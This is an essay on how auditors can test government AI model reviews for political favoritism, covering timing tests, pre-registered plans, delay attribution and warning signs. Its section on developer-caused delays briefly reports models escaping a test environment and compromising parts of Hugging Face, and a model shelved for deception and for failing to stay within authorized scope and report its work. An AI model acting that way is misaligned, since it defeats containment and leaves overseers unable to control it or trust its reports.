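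An auditor can test whether decisions fall near political events by coincidence, starting by listing the events before looking at the review dates. Suppose officials made five decisions about one developer in a year, and four came within three days of a listed event. The auditor moves all five decisions one week later and counts the matches again, then repeats this for every shift up to 51 weeks, wrapping dates that run past December back to January. Shifting by whole weeks keeps the weekdays the same. If only one of the 51 shifted calendars has four or more matches, then two of the 52 calendars, including the real one, have that many, or about 4 percent.

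That would be a reason to ask who knew about both the decision and the event. It wouldn't show that one caused the other, because officials may schedule all sorts of announcements around the same summit or session of Congress.

#### Rules registered in advance

An auditor who tries enough comparisons will find apparent favoritism by chance. Suppose the auditor defines favored firms in three ways (by donations, government contracts or White House meetings) and times four stages of review, for a total of 12 comparisons. If officials treat everyone alike and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 46 percent. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance would be somewhat lower, but still far above 5 percent.

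The auditor should therefore publish a plan before seeing the data. The plan should state which firms count as favored, which stage matters most, how pauses and withdrawals will be treated, and how large a gap would trigger a closer look. If officials might change their behavior to pass a known test, the auditor could publish only a hash of the plan at first and release the text afterward.

### Delays that the developer causes

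In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

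GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it had canceled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and reporting its own work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the company saw what it considered high levels of deception. IANS describes the decision as OpenAI's own and mentions no government request.

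Suppose, in an invented case, that OpenAI releases a model 40 days late. It spent 16 of those days retraining a safeguard and 6 answering questions. Officials spent 13 days testing the model and took 5 to respond to the list of partners. A rival's model is only 25 days late, but officials caused the whole delay. The government therefore held up the rival for longer, 25 days against 18. An investigator who had only the planned and actual release dates might count both delays entirely as government holds and conclude that officials were treating OpenAI badly.

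A developer could also describe a delay as its own choice when officials had privately pressed for it. The best check is whether the company had its internal test results and decided to wait before it first discussed a delay with officials. In Astra's case, OpenAI and the White House official gave the same account, though both might prefer it to one involving pressure. OpenAI had openly acknowledged the government's part in the limited launch of GPT-5.6, so it is less likely to have hidden a similar request two months later.

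Limited launches raise the same question. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic choose to give some models to selected partners first. OpenAI released Astra to businesses first and described the limits on the model's advanced hacking skills as a safeguard. But the government's withheld messages approving trusted partners continue until September 17, two weeks after Astra's release. Officials may have helped choose some of Astra's early users, and only the messages could show whether they did.

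### Warning signs and innocent explanations

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A connected firm gets a much quicker review than a similar firm | Reviewers know the firm, or it submitted better documents | Waits of equally experienced firms without connections |
| A review stops for weeks with no written question | The developer is retraining the model | Dated messages from both sides |
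| A major question arrives just before the deadline | A test finished late or turned up something new | Whether reviewers could have asked it on the first day, and whether the answer changed anything |
| A senior official keeps asking about one model | The official asks about every late review, or there is an emergency | Calls about other firms, and the pace of work before and after each call |
| A decision breaks with the agency's usual practice | The product is unusual | Written reasons, and how staff handled the closest earlier cases |
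| Several small firms withdraw | Their products were weak, or they ran out of money | Interviews with the firms, and blind re-scoring of their files |
| Contacts or dates are missing from a file | Staff keep poor records | Whether other firms' files have the same gaps |

The FDA's refusal to review Moderna's flu shot application illustrates the break with usual practice. Citeline calls the company an outlier among recipients of such refusal letters, because most of them concern drugs for rare diseases and nervous system disorders. That is a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove a political motive, since even an experienced company can submit a seriously flawed application.

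An auditor has to know how often a warning sign appears in ordinary cases to judge how much it means, so some of the files should be chosen at random. Suppose three of four suspicious files have unlogged phone calls. If seven of ten randomly chosen files have them too, the agency has a record-keeping problem, and the calls are weak evidence of favoritism. If none of the ten do, the auditor should find out who made the calls and question them separately from the reviewers.
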